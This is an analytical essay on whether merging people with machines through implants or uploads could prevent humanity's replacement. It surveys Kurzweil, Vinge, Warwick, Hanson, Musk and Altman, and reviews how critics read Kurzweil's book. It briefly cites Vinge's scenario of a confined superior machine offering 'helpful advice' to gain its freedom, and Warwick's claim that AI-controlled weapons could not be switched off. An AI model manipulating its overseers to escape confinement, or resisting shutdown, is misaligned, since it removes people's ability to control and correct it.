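In 2099, all the human brains on Earth would supply one part in 10²⁹ of the computing. The same fraction of the Earth's mass would be about 0.06 grams, or two or three grains of rice. By this measure it would be a world of machines, and calling it a merger changes very little.

Someone who holds the pattern view can fairly call the number irrelevant, because it counts neurons and not people. Most of it comes from the growth of individuals. Each virtual person has 10⁴³ calculations per second, 10²⁷ times as many as a brain, while the population is only a hundred times larger. What a woman knew at five may be a tiny part of what she knows at seventy, but nobody concludes that she has been lost. Computing is also a strange measure of importance, since Molly has heard that scanning for viruses uses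 more than half the capacity of the network she lives on.

The reply is good but incomplete. If all ten billion people moved into machines and each took an equal share, they would make up one percent of the trillion. Even if every upload survived, the other 99 percent would be minds that had never been human, unless the uploads had made a great many copies of themselves.

The size of each mind also matters on the pattern view, which holds that a person survives as long as his or her organisation continues. Survival on this view doesn't depend on how much of the computing happens in neurons, but it matters how much of the organisation is still the person's own. If one part in 10²⁷ of a mind comes from the woman who first had the implant, and the rest was added later from elsewhere, her survival depends on whether that small part still guides the whole.

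### Consent and those who refuse

Even if everyone who merges does so willingly, their consent is less secure than it looks. A surgeon normally tells a patient the chance of dying during an operation. With uploading, the surgeon could report that the machine works and that the new mind is cheerful, but not whether the patient will survive, because philosophers disagree about that and no test can settle it.

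People may find it harder to leave a machine existence than to enter one. In Kurzweil's 2099, those who had uploaded to escape death would have lost the freedom to die, because the law requires everyone to keep at least three backup copies no more than ten minutes old, with one of them under the authorities' control. A movement is campaigning for the right to delete oneself completely. Molly sees both sides, since she also thinks destroying knowledge is a sin.

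People who refuse to merge have not consented to the world that results. In the future Kurzweil imagined, "grandfather legislation" protects the people he called MOSHs, who still think mainly with neurons. His character Molly assures him that her side has a lot of respect for them, but adds that the law requires it. She also mentions that anyone doing serious work has to have merged.

At Kurzweil's projected prices, computing equal to all ten billion unenhanced brains would cost a hundred-billionth of a dollar. Nobody would need to employ unenhanced humans, and their safety would depend on a law that stronger beings had passed and could repeal. Their lives might be pleasant, but they would be in the position Moravec predicted for the whole species, and worse off in one respect. Moravec's retired humans are all in the same situation and keep the vote, whereas Kurzweil's unenhanced humans are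 a minority whose former neighbours have surpassed them.

Agar expected such a gap to be dangerous. In *Liberal Eugenics* he had used Thomas Jefferson's image of some people born with saddles on their backs and others born booted and spurred to ride them. Later, in *Humanity's End*, he thought enhanced people might surpass ordinary people in ability by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees. People who expected to live for thousands of years would have more to lose from disease, and might think it reasonable to test their medicines on those with only decades left.

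The sociologist James Hughes hoped that democracy would prevent this. He predicted a society in which humans, apes and enhanced people would share rights because they are all persons. Agar asked how anyone would bring about such a change in attitudes. As Bronstein noted, chimpanzees have no political protection today, and even animal rights campaigners put human beings first in an emergency.

Bronstein added that the argument about choice tends to leave out the world's poor, many of whom cannot afford to avoid malaria. They would never decide whether to merge or remain as they are, because no one would offer them the operation.

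## Could merging have prevented replacement?

Several writers recommended merging with machines as a defence. They expected machines to overtake people who stayed as they were, and hoped that people linked to computers would keep up. Vernor Vinge proposed one version of this in 1993, and Max More proposed another in 2000, when he advised people to absorb each advance. By then, a British engineer, Kevin Warwick, had already had a chip put in his own arm.

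### Vinge on intelligence amplification

Vinge made his proposal in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and thought it might wipe out the human race. He did not believe laws could stop it, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a country banning it would only let somebody else get it first. He also doubted that people could keep a superior machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

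People could still influence how superhuman intelligence began. Vinge thought that intelligence amplification, or linking people to computers, was very likely an easier route than the artificial intelligence project most people imagined, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He thought a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

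Most of the projects Vernor Vinge recommended needed no surgery. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and wanted programs that took guidance from users as well as giving them answers. He thought the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list.

Vinge was more cautious about wiring computers to brains. A slow connection might work even if the surgeon placed it imprecisely, because brains are good at learning, and 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast connection without taking over one of the brain's existing channels would be much harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be present while the brain was forming, which would mean his readers were already too old for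 the best kind of link, and he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer than artificial intelligence, but he admitted that it had not. One of his informal reviewers told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine designed from nothing might be kinder than an enhanced human, whose mind would still have "a kernel based on fang and talon". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to merge for safety, because the human part of the combination could be the dangerous part.

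Vernor Vinge thought the best anyone could hope for was that humans would become their own successors and treat unaltered humans well. Even then, he doubted that a mind that had grown for thousands of years would feel much kinship with the person it had once been.

### Warwick's implants

Warwick was professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article for Times Higher Education, he argued that people dominate the Earth only because they are the most intelligent things on it, and that machines would soon take that position. He expected armies to give intelligent networks control of their weapons, because the side with the slower system would lose. Nobody would then dare switch the machines off, since that would leave their own side defenceless. He told readers to prepare for slavery, "human farms" and perhaps life as pets.

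His remedy at the time was political. The publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (1997), the book he was promoting, mentions an urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty. A year later he wrote *In the Mind of the Machine*, which has a chapter set in 2050. In a passage that Jim Fehlinger quoted in a mailing-list message, *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, machines keep many humans as labourers and give them orders in a very limited vocabulary.

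In August 1998 a doctor put a glass capsule containing a chip under the skin of Warwick's left arm. For nine days, doors opened and lights came on as he walked around his department. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* pointed out that a smart card in his jacket pocket would have done the same. Warwick told the newspaper about a school of thought that people could keep up with machines by using implants. By October 1999 he held this view himself. He told Salon, in *Professor cyborg*, that machine intelligence had to be connected to the human brain somehow, and called it "a race against time".

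In *Cyborg 1.0* (2000), an article for *Wired*, Warwick promised only that his project would give humans a chance to "hang in there a bit longer". He wanted people and computers to evolve together gradually, because he thought people who stayed separate would become second-class citizens.

In 2002, Warwick had a more ambitious implant, which connected the nerves of his forearm to a computer. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* described how he squeezed his hand into a fist in New York and a robotic hand in Reading, 3,400 miles away, copied the movement. The experiment showed that nerve signals could control a distant machine, but not that a machine could make a person more intelligent, which his argument required.

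A couple of days into the first experiment, Warwick felt attached to the computer, and when the doctor removed the chip he felt as though a friend had died. He wondered in *Wired* whether people who merged might come to value machines above other people's lives, and he thought cyborgs would probably look down on humans who had not "evolved". If he was right, some people who merged to protect humanity would stop wanting to protect it.

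### Brooks and the robot-people

Rodney Brooks, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was much more relaxed. Reporters kept asking him whether robots would take over. In *People are Morphing into Machines* (2000), a short piece for the website Edge, he answered that they never would, because people were becoming machines and there would be no people left to take over from. He pointed to cochlear and retinal implants, and to a colleague who had lost both legs and stepped out of a lift on prototype robotic ones. He expected that schools would soon have to stop children from using internet implants in examinations, and that before long the examinations would require them.

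Brooks concluded that "the robot-people" would stay a step ahead of "the pure robots". He repeated the argument in his book *Flesh and Machines* (2002). *Now monkeys control robots*, a review in Times Higher Education, noted that he also expected personal computers to surpass the human brain in computing power within twenty years.

Brooks's examples support only half of this. They show that people readily accept machines in their bodies, but artificial legs and ears don't help anyone outthink a robot. He seems to have assumed that a person joined to a machine has everything the machine has and a human mind as well, in which case the robot-people would be ahead.

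### What the defence needs

A simple inequality shows what could go wrong with Brooks's assumption. Let M be the ability of the best free-standing machine. A merged person can use only some of that ability, U, because it has to pass through a connection to the brain. The person's own brain adds a further amount, H. The merged person stays ahead if

U + H > M

which is the same as saying that the brain adds more than the connection loses. Abilities do not really add up so neatly, but the inequality makes two requirements clear. Links to the brain must improve about as fast as free-standing machines do, or U will fall far behind M. The human part must also go on adding something useful, because once H is zero the best a merged person can do is draw level.

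The third requirement for this defence is that enough people merge with machines. An implant that makes one woman more capable gives her neighbours another competitor, instead of protecting them as a vaccine would.

### How fast brain links have improved

An implant doesn't need to contain a powerful computer. Warwick planned for his second implant only to send and receive signals, with no processing inside it. Someone with such an implant could therefore switch to a faster computer without another operation. The connection would be harder to upgrade, because only a surgeon can replace electrodes in a brain.

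Electrodes have improved slowly. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (2017) reports on three volunteers, one of whom received an array of 96 electrodes in December 2012. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put a device with 1,024 electrodes into its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. That is about eleven times as many in eleven years. If the number had doubled every year, as Kurzweil assumed computing power would, it would have grown 2,048-fold. Much research still relies on the older hardware. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (2026) describes four men who had no more than 96 electrodes in each array in the motor cortex, which controls movement.

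The table compares how fast some of these links carry information with the rates Vinge mentioned in 1993. The figures for moving a cursor combine speed and accuracy in choosing targets on a screen.

| Link | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Fastest volunteer in the 2017 study, moving a cursor by thought | About 4 |
| Arbaugh in 2024, according to Neuralink | 8 |
| Neuralink's engineers, using an ordinary mouse | About 10 |
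| Vinge's useful rate for stroke patients | 100 |
| Vinge's estimate for the optic nerve | 1,000,000 |

Implants that decode attempted speech are better for conversation. In 2023 two Californian teams reported speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute, at most about half the speed of ordinary talk. These results are very valuable for people who cannot move or speak, but they don't exceed what healthy people can already do. Arbaugh's implant, similarly, let him approach the performance of a healthy person with a mouse.

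The rates these implants have reached are all for information leaving the brain. To keep up with machines, people would also need implants that carry information into the brain, as Vinge's link to the optic nerve would. Arbaugh's implant does not do this, so he reads a computer's answers on a screen.

Neuralink's implant, which lets people with paralysis control computers, was still experimental in late 2026. In November the American drug regulator allowed the company to start the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States, a late-stage trial that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with more than 30 participants by then. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that implants for memory and reasoning would be available by 2029.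 His prediction about cochlear implants did better, as about a million people had received one by 2022.

Other companies hope to do without electrodes. One of them, Aleph, argued in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of the brain, while thoughts are spread all over it. Aleph uses ultrasound to follow the blood that flows to active neurons, and in June 2026 it published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. This method covers far more of the brain than electrodes do, but the blood responds late, by one to two seconds according to *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026). Systems that use ultrasound both to read the brain and to influence it had only reached proof of concept.

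Meanwhile, AI systems that needed no connection to a brain had improved a great deal. By the end of 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had settled several famous open problems in mathematics. A breakthrough in ultrasound or some other method could still speed up brain-computer links, but people using them would have to catch up with the machines, whereas Brooks had expected people to be ahead from the start.

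### What the human part adds

Chess provides a small test of the second requirement, one Vinge had proposed himself. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue the year before, played a match in Spain in which both players could consult computers. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at judging which program to trust and when. For several years a person and a program together were stronger than either alone.

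The advantage did not last. The human players got no worse at chess, but the programs kept improving until a human partner could add almost nothing, and a player who overruled the program was usually making a mistake.

Chess is a narrow game with fixed rules, and people may remain useful for much longer in work where the goal is unclear. But Vinge's remark about intelligence tests suggests how even that role might shrink. In his 1993 example, the computer was a tool that helped someone with a PhD do well on a written test, and systems that prove major theorems can now do well on such a test without that person.

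A difference in speed makes this worse. Vinge's story of the prisoner and the slow masters was about confined machines, but it also applies to someone whose electronic part thinks a million times faster than her neurons. In the time her neurons take to form one opinion, the electronics could do the equivalent of weeks of thinking. She might still feel in charge, but in practice she would be approving conclusions she had no time to check.

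One objection is that people contribute purpose by deciding what the machines think about. This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it does not make a merged person more capable than a machine that pursues its own goals. People also don't need an implant to direct a machine, since they can give it instructions by speaking.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Suppose instead that the technology succeeds completely and people can move their minds into computers. The machine then has no separate human part to slow it down, and every mind in it began as a human one. Hanson showed in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that most people could still be replaced.

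Robin Hanson, who later became a professor of economics, assumed that researchers would learn to copy brains before they learned to design intelligence. An uploaded person could work, and technicians could copy her as easily as any other program. The copy would be fully trained from the start, whereas a child takes twenty years to raise and educate.

Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer with no strong feelings about whether more versions of her exist. She would agree to be copied if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. If the copy could not afford its own computer, an investor could lend it the money and take repayments from its wages.

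Suppose that a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer needs $20,000 a year to run its computer and repay its loan, and another $10,000 for a life it considers worth living. While contract lawyers earn $100,000, each new copy makes a comfortable profit, so the original lawyer and her lenders keep making them. They stop when competition has pushed the wage down to $30,000. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share of them are copies of the same woman. A lawyer with an ordinary body, who needs $50,000 for a house and food, has had to leave the profession, as has any upload who insists on better conditions.

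Only a few uploads would have to think like this for wages to collapse. Most people might find copying themselves repulsive, but this would only reduce their share of the population. Hanson expected investors to look for capable people who would work for very little and who valued life even when it was hard. After many rounds of copying, such people would dominate. They would give up pleasures that did not make them more productive, have few children, and regard the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. He thought that if uploading was expensive at first, billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every job.

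By the definitions used here, this is merger for a few dozen people and something very like replacement for everyone else. In perhaps a few years, competition has selected a rival species from among human minds, without anyone building one, and that species can keep little of what the people it started from valued.

Hanson was optimistic. He expected total wealth to grow so fast that people who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still become richer every year. He preferred taxing uploads to banning them, and he thought that uploads who lived and traded among ordinary people would be unlikely to revolt. He advised readers to diversify their savings, and said that those who did not want many copies of themselves should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

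This is reasonable advice to people with savings. Someone whose only asset is the ability to work would lose it and depend on the tax. The owners would depend on billions of faster minds continuing to respect the property of a small, slow minority. Moravec's retired humans are in the same position, although they live off robots.

Capable AI has arrived before human brain emulation, the reverse of the order Hanson assumed. Work towards emulation has so far reached only insects and fragments of mammal brains. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, a large group of scientists, published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Researchers used it to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar. In April 2025 another project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a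 mouse's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of the chemistry that an emulation would have to copy.

AI programs that could do the same work would make uploading even less useful as a defence. Hanson's uploads could earn a living because no machine could do their work more cheaply. But his argument about wages does not depend on the copied workers having once been human. It applies at least as well to AI programs, which are just as easy to copy and need no volunteer.

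### Musk, Altman and Kurzweil after 2015

Merging became a more popular defence as AI improved. In *The Merge*, a LIFE cover story about Arbaugh, Vance reported that Musk believes humans and machines will become one. Musk had explained why at a Dubai conference in February 2017. He said computers could communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone managed about ten. He thought a faster connection might let people and machines work as one, which could help control AI and keep people useful.

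The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister replied to him in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a paper in the journal *Neuron*. They gathered measurements of typing, speaking, playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded, and found that people make decisions at around ten bits per second in all of them. The senses take in vastly more, but the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister think the limit is set by the speed of thought rather than the speed of the fingers, so a person with an implant would still communicate at about ten bits per second and could do just as well with a telephone.

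Their evidence comes from ordinary brains, and Musk could answer that a good enough implant would change how the brain works. That would require something like the device Vinge imagined, which grows up with its owner. Neuralink's implant, which adds a thousand electrodes to an adult's motor cortex, is far more limited.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a more political argument in *The Merge* (2017). He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He therefore thought merging was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

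Altman defined merging broadly enough to include both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He believed it had already begun, because phones directed people's actions and search engines shaped their thinking. But a person and a chatbot who are friends remain separate and could still come into conflict. His examples are also odd ones to use for a defence against replacement, since in each the machine influences the person. He wanted "one team" whose members all cared about each other's well-being, which depends on the machines' goals rather than on how quickly people can communicate with them.

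In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) doubted that the merge had begun and observed that Altman's version of the future "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". An implant that a person fully controls would not need the machine's consent, but it would not unite two species.

In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the first funding round came to $252 million. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the company would develop safe interfaces with much higher bandwidth, so that anyone could "seamlessly interact with AI". OpenAI expected AI to speed up the research and interpret noisy brain signals. This plan reverses the order that Vinge and Brooks had in mind, since powerful free-standing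 AI comes first and people then use it to build the link that was supposed to keep them level with it.

The same reversal appears in *Humanity's Next Leap*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay that cites Altman. It argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without "the accelerated fusion of man and machine", and predicts that they will gamble on AI in the meantime.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expected AI to reach the human level by 2029. He expected tiny robots to connect the outer layers of the human brain to computers during the 2030s, and people to multiply their intelligence millions of times by 2045. If he is right about the first two dates, machines will be at least as intelligent as people for one to ten years before anyone can merge with them, and people will need some other protection until then.

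## Did talk of merging hide the prospect of replacement?

If merging would have come too late to protect people from replacement, readers in the 1990s had good reason to want to know. One charge against Kurzweil is that he made this harder to see by calling the future a merger, which may have led people to expect that they would carry on in a world that, by his own forecast, would belong mostly to machines. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is the best place to test the charge, because it contains the forecast and imaginary conversations with Molly, who lives through it.

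### The sentence Kurzweil took back

In his prologue, Kurzweil wrote that human beings would soon no longer be the most capable beings on the planet, then withdrew the statement because it depends on how people define "human". If the word means people with living brains, machines have become the most capable beings, but if it also covers machines that claim to be human, humans still are. The world of 2099 is the same in both cases, so the broader definition can hide the replacement of people with living brains.

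Kurzweil did this openly, and he predicted that "the definition of who we are" would be the main political and philosophical issue of the next century. But he did not keep to the wider meaning. Later in the prologue, he described a new intelligence that would compete with human intelligence and then exceed it, and he complained that most forecasters ignored machines "with their own opinions and agendas". Anyone who kept reading would meet the withdrawn statement again in the epilogue, where computing technology "inevitably and rapidly overtakes the species that invented it", and this time he did not withdraw it.

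Kurzweil treated the word "machine" in a similar way. In chapter 7, he told readers who disliked the idea of moving into machinery that much of their unease came from their concept of the word, which would change along with their minds. He may be right, but the new concept would come too late to help anyone decide whether to move. When he asks Molly in 2099 whether she is a machine, she says it is not for her to say, as though he had asked whether she was brilliant.

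### "We", gradual change and marriage

Kurzweil's "we" refers to different groups in different passages. In chapter 6, a scanned mind wakes up in a computer and insists that it is conscious. "We'll believe him," Kurzweil wrote, where "we" means the people watching from outside. On the next page "we port ourselves" to the new technology, so "we" are now inside the computer. In the epilogue he mentioned "our descendants and their technology" and added that there was no distinction between the two. He ended the book by describing the fate of the universe as a decision that "we will intelligently consider when the time is right".

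People often use "we" loosely. Americans say that "we" landed on the Moon, although only twelve of them did, and they don't mean that they were there themselves. Kurzweil, however, was offering his readers a place among the survivors. A reader who died in 2030, or whose upload turned out to be somebody else, would not be part of that "we". Molly uses the word more strictly, in a way that excludes Kurzweil. In 2099 she tells him, a visitor from 1999, that "we" have a lot of respect for people like him, and she says "You MOSHs always were a pushover" when he gives up an argument about her identity.

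Kurzweil treated gradual change as a warning in the prologue and as a reassurance in chapter 7. In the prologue he wrote that machine intelligence "will sneak up on us", as it had on Kasparov, who was confident in 1990 that no computer would come close to beating him. Chess programs gained about forty-five rating points a year, and Kasparov lost to one in 1997. In chapter 7 Kurzweil wrote that people will add to their brains little by little, so they won't have to make the change all at once. Hillis offered Joy the same reassurance over dinner.

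Kasparov's defeat shows that replacement can be gradual too. In Kurzweil's epilogue, engineers transfer the brain to computers "region by region" and "ultimately replace" its organs, and a few lines later he calls the result "a complete merger". A person living through the change could not tell from its pace whether people were merging with machines or being replaced by them.

The book's jacket promised a "marriage of human sensitivity and artificial intelligence" that would improve the way people live. Kurzweil may not have written the jacket, and although its metaphor suggests that both partners gain, a machine takes a man's place in his story. In 2019 Molly has a husband, Ben, and a virtual assistant called George, and she is not sure that George has feelings. By 2029 she and George are a couple, she and Ben having broken up three years earlier, after seventeen years.

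Either side can also refuse a marriage. When Molly suggests in chapter 6 that people might stop building such machines, Kurzweil answers that the law of accelerating returns rules this out. He describes the road ahead as "paved with gold" and full of benefits that nobody will resist. If people really cannot stop, they are not choosing the outcome, even if the benefits make it more pleasant.

### Who counts as a person in 2029

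In Kurzweil's 2029, people have barely begun to merge with machines. Implants for memory and reasoning are only becoming available, and Molly has just spent three tedious years studying for her work on the census, even with an implant and George's help. Machines already do much of the running of society, often under human names. George has invented a way to detect unhealthy cells, but Molly holds the patent because he has no legal standing. A program will hear the lawsuit over it, officially on behalf of a human judge, but such programs make most of the decisions because the cases have become too complicated for people to handle in time. Machines also review any significant decision before they carry it out.

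If replacement is partly about who holds power, much of it has happened here before most people have merged with machines.

In his forecast, Kurzweil also explained why so few people object. Engineers designed the early machines to be subservient, so the machines have never shown the public "a threatening 'face'". They are vastly superior to people in many ways, but "for reasons of political sensitivity" they generally do not press the point. Kurzweil described this tact openly, though a critic might accuse him of it too.

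Molly sits in on a commission preparing the next census, though she has no vote. Its members cannot agree on who is a person. Virtual persons can combine or split, and Molly says George could submit thousands of personalities if he wanted to. Some programs claim to have once been particular people, but the commission considers them imitations. Kurzweil suggests a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Molly objects that too many machines would pass, and that the commission would first have to decide who was human enough to be the judge.

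For now, politics seems to require that anyone counted have at least some unenhanced neurons. A few machines get counted anyway by passing for human, which they appear to enjoy as a game.

The census makes the prologue's question a matter of counting. A narrow rule for who counts as human would give about 12 billion people with a tiny share of the world's intelligence, while a wide rule would give a larger and far more capable humanity, many of whom were never born.

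Kurzweil says in this conversation that the commission should count machines that come from a full scan of a particular person's brain, and he tells Molly that a "personality emulation just doesn't cut it". He has no difficulty drawing this line between merger and replacement. Molly would prefer a wider definition, largely because she finds George wiser and gentler than anyone on the commission.

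In his forecast for 2099, Kurzweil used the phrase "software-based humans" for both uploaded people and machines built from general models of the brain. He had distinguished between the two a chapter earlier, so this is the strongest evidence in the book that its wording hides something.

### The big spider

By 2099 Molly and George have joined their minds. Kurzweil asks whether this was like a corporate merger, and Molly says it was more like joining two societies. He then asks about the female spider that eats the little male. Molly corrects him, saying that George is "the big spider" and comparing his mind to a large solar system. George began as a virtual assistant and was never scanned from a human brain, so most of the joint mind comes from a machine. Because only one spider survives, the joke suggests replacement more openly than the word "merger", which people in business also use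 when a large company takes over a small one.

MOSHs, the people who still think mostly with neurons, are protected by law but have no serious work. A passage about music shows how far they have also dropped out of the culture. Molly is finishing a symphony that no MOSH could follow, partly because it uses frequencies they cannot hear. Composers also write pieces within MOSH limits, treating these as an extra constraint, much as a modern composer might write for an old instrument. When Kurzweil asks whether anyone plays these pieces to MOSHs, Molly calls it an interesting idea and says that MOSHs are "not that easy to find anymore".

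Even some of the remaining holdouts may be enhanced. One group, inspired by a manifesto that Kaczynski wrote in prison, is committed to staying unenhanced, but Molly has heard one of its discussion leaders speak and is certain that the woman has an implant.

In Kurzweil's imagined future, Molly says that counting individuals turned out not to mean much, so the authorities count calculations instead. The dispute of 2029 has therefore ended without an answer, and no one collects the one statistic that could have shown what share of the world's minds began as human beings. Kurzweil did not supply that figure either. Individual histories are no easier to check. Molly's friend Shelby says she was a cow until someone brought her over and enhanced her, but no one believes her.

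Molly also has a recurring dream in which she walks through millions of buildings and finds them all empty. The dream ends in dread, and then she cannot think about it. Kurzweil guesses that the dream is about the endlessness of time and that some "antidepression algorithm" has removed the feeling. A reader might equally see the empty buildings as a world that people have left.

In the epilogue, Kurzweil lists some questions he forgot to ask Molly, including "What about babies and children?" He decides that nobody needs to answer them yet. Molly's children are almost ninety. If no others are born, the MOSHs are the last generation of biological humans, but Kurzweil never said whether that was so.

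### How readers described the book

Several reviewers readily saw the prospect of replacement. In *Hello, HAL*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1999) reviewed books by Kurzweil, Moravec and a third author for The New York Times. He summed up all three as forecasting that people would cede their "outdated flesh, blood and neural tissue" to circuits, and concluded, "The future belongs to the robots." He linked the idea that mechanical descendants would gradually replace people specifically to Moravec, but he thought the books largely overlapped.

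Gary Chapman of the University of Texas reached a similar conclusion in *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, published in the Los Angeles Times in March 1999. He wrote that both Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to supersede people as a species. More than 300 people had just attended a symposium at Indiana University subtitled "The End of Humanity?", and Chapman thought the question was reasonable given what the two men had written.

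The sharpest comment on merging came from John Casti (1999), in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, a review of two books for *Nature*. Casti began by noting that about 99 percent of all species are extinct, and said that both books predict the end for humans around the middle of the century. He wrote of Kurzweil's implants and uploads that humans would not exactly disappear, because they would merge with the machines. "Isn't that comforting?" he added, evidently unconvinced by the reassurance. He ended by calling the two books a blueprint for pushing *Homo sapiens* "off centre-stage", and recommended both.

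Journalists who interviewed Kurzweil gave a brighter picture. Daniel Lyons's *Forbes* interview, *Immortality at last* (1998), introduced the book as a forecast of people who are half human and half machine. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* (March 1999) called the idea of copying a brain into a computer shocking, but said Kurzweil's calm predictions made it all "sound less threatening". MIT Technology Review's *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000) presented mind scanning as a way for readers tired of their bodies to live for ever.

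In *On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines* (Sawyer and Dewdney, 1999), the novelist Robert Sawyer debated Kurzweil's forecasts with the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney. Sawyer recalled Kurzweil's remark that there seems to be room for only one intelligent species, as the Neanderthals discovered. Sawyer considered it a "blind spot" that Kurzweil still expected people and machines to live side by side, and thought flesh-and-blood humanity would lose. Kurzweil's answer was that people would merge with the machines, but Sawyer did not consider this when he raised the problem.

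Dewdney thought Kurzweil would probably not enjoy eternal life in a computer, because he would live it "as an unconscious entity". He then imagined the remaining humans storing everyone who had uploaded, criminals included, in vast buildings and making a better world without them. Dewdney was joking, but his version reverses Kurzweil's future, because the people who merge are the ones who disappear.

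In *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, William Dembski reprinted a passage he had published in October 1999. Dembski, a philosopher and mathematician, had moderated a discussion of the book at the conference where Joy met Kurzweil. In the passage, he described a divided future in which uploaded people would be conditionally immortal and would quickly lead every part of society, while anyone who refused to be uploaded would become a "pet".

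Robert Killheffer (1999) compared the two endings most directly, in a *Books* column for *Fantasy & Science Fiction*. He wrote that the majority in Kurzweil's future had made "the leap into virtual immortality", and he found Moravec's distant future more radical and more worrying. But he noticed that by 2099 Molly uses only a small part of herself to talk to Kurzweil, and that although she can simulate an old-style human personality, "she is one no longer". He also thought Kurzweil relied too much on inevitability and had skipped the question of why anyone would want this.

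After reading the *Forbes* interview, Hal Finney (1998) told a mailing list, in *Immortality at last Ray Kurzweil's new book is a real stunner*, that Kurzweil's ideas sounded very similar to Moravec's.

The table sorts these readers by whether they presented Kurzweil's ending as an escape from replacement or as a form of it.

| Reader | Kurzweil's ending, as the reader described it | Escape or replacement |
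|---|---|---|
| Finney, November 1998 | Much the same as Moravec's | Did not say |
| Lyons, November 1998 | Immortality, in a world where the new entities hold power | Both |
| McGinn, January 1999 | People give way to circuits | Replacement |
| Casti, February 1999 | People leave the stage by merging | Replacement |
| The Christian Science Monitor, March 1999 | People can copy themselves into machines | Escape |
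| Los Angeles Times, March 1999 | Machines supersede the species | Replacement |
| Sawyer, April 1999 | A golden age alongside the machines | Escape, which he doubted |
| Dewdney, April 1999 | A heaven for uploaded minds | Escape, which he doubted |
| Dembski, October 1999 | Immortality for some, life as pets for the rest | Both |
| Killheffer, autumn 1999 | Virtual immortality for most people | Escape, with reservations |
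| MIT Technology Review, January 2000 | A way to live for ever | Escape |

Three of the eleven reported only replacement. All three also discussed Moravec's book, which may have made replacement easier to see. But Killheffer discussed both books too, and leaned towards escape. The three interviews leaned the same way, as one would expect with Kurzweil answering the questions.

Eleven readers cannot show how the public took the book. They were mostly professional writers or enthusiasts, their pieces happen to have survived online, and another person could sort several of those pieces differently. Nobody seems to have asked ordinary buyers what they thought would happen to them. An experiment could test how the talk of merging affected readers by giving one group the forecast as Kurzweil wrote it and another the same facts without any mention of merging.

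The dispute over consciousness may have drawn at least as much attention away from replacement as talk of merging did, since people can argue at length about whether a machine understands Chinese without asking who will own the Earth. McGinn thought Searle's Chinese Room was a "devastating" argument against the idea that machines could understand. Moravec replied in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999* that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of conversation.

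### The defence of Kurzweil

Kurzweil stated his conclusions openly. The contents page of his book mentions both the software-based majority of 2099 and the isolation of people without implants. He goes further in the conversations with Molly, where he gives her a dream about empty buildings and makes George the big spider. An author who wanted only to soothe his readers would probably have left those details out.

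The redefinition of "human" is also easier to defend than it first appears. Kurzweil believed that uploaded minds would be people, with human memories and feelings. Anyone who believes this has good reason to call them human, and would think it prejudiced not to. He was less certain that an upload would be the same person as the original. When Molly presses him about this in chapter 6, he admits the problem but calls it "a little glitch", which greatly understates the possibility that everyone who uploads dies.

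Moravec, who predicted that machines would replace humanity, also used comforting language about them. Killheffer thought Moravec felt no regret about humanity's passing mainly because he regarded the machines as children. The 1988 Kirkus reviewer even came away from *Mind Children* believing that the robots would not take over.

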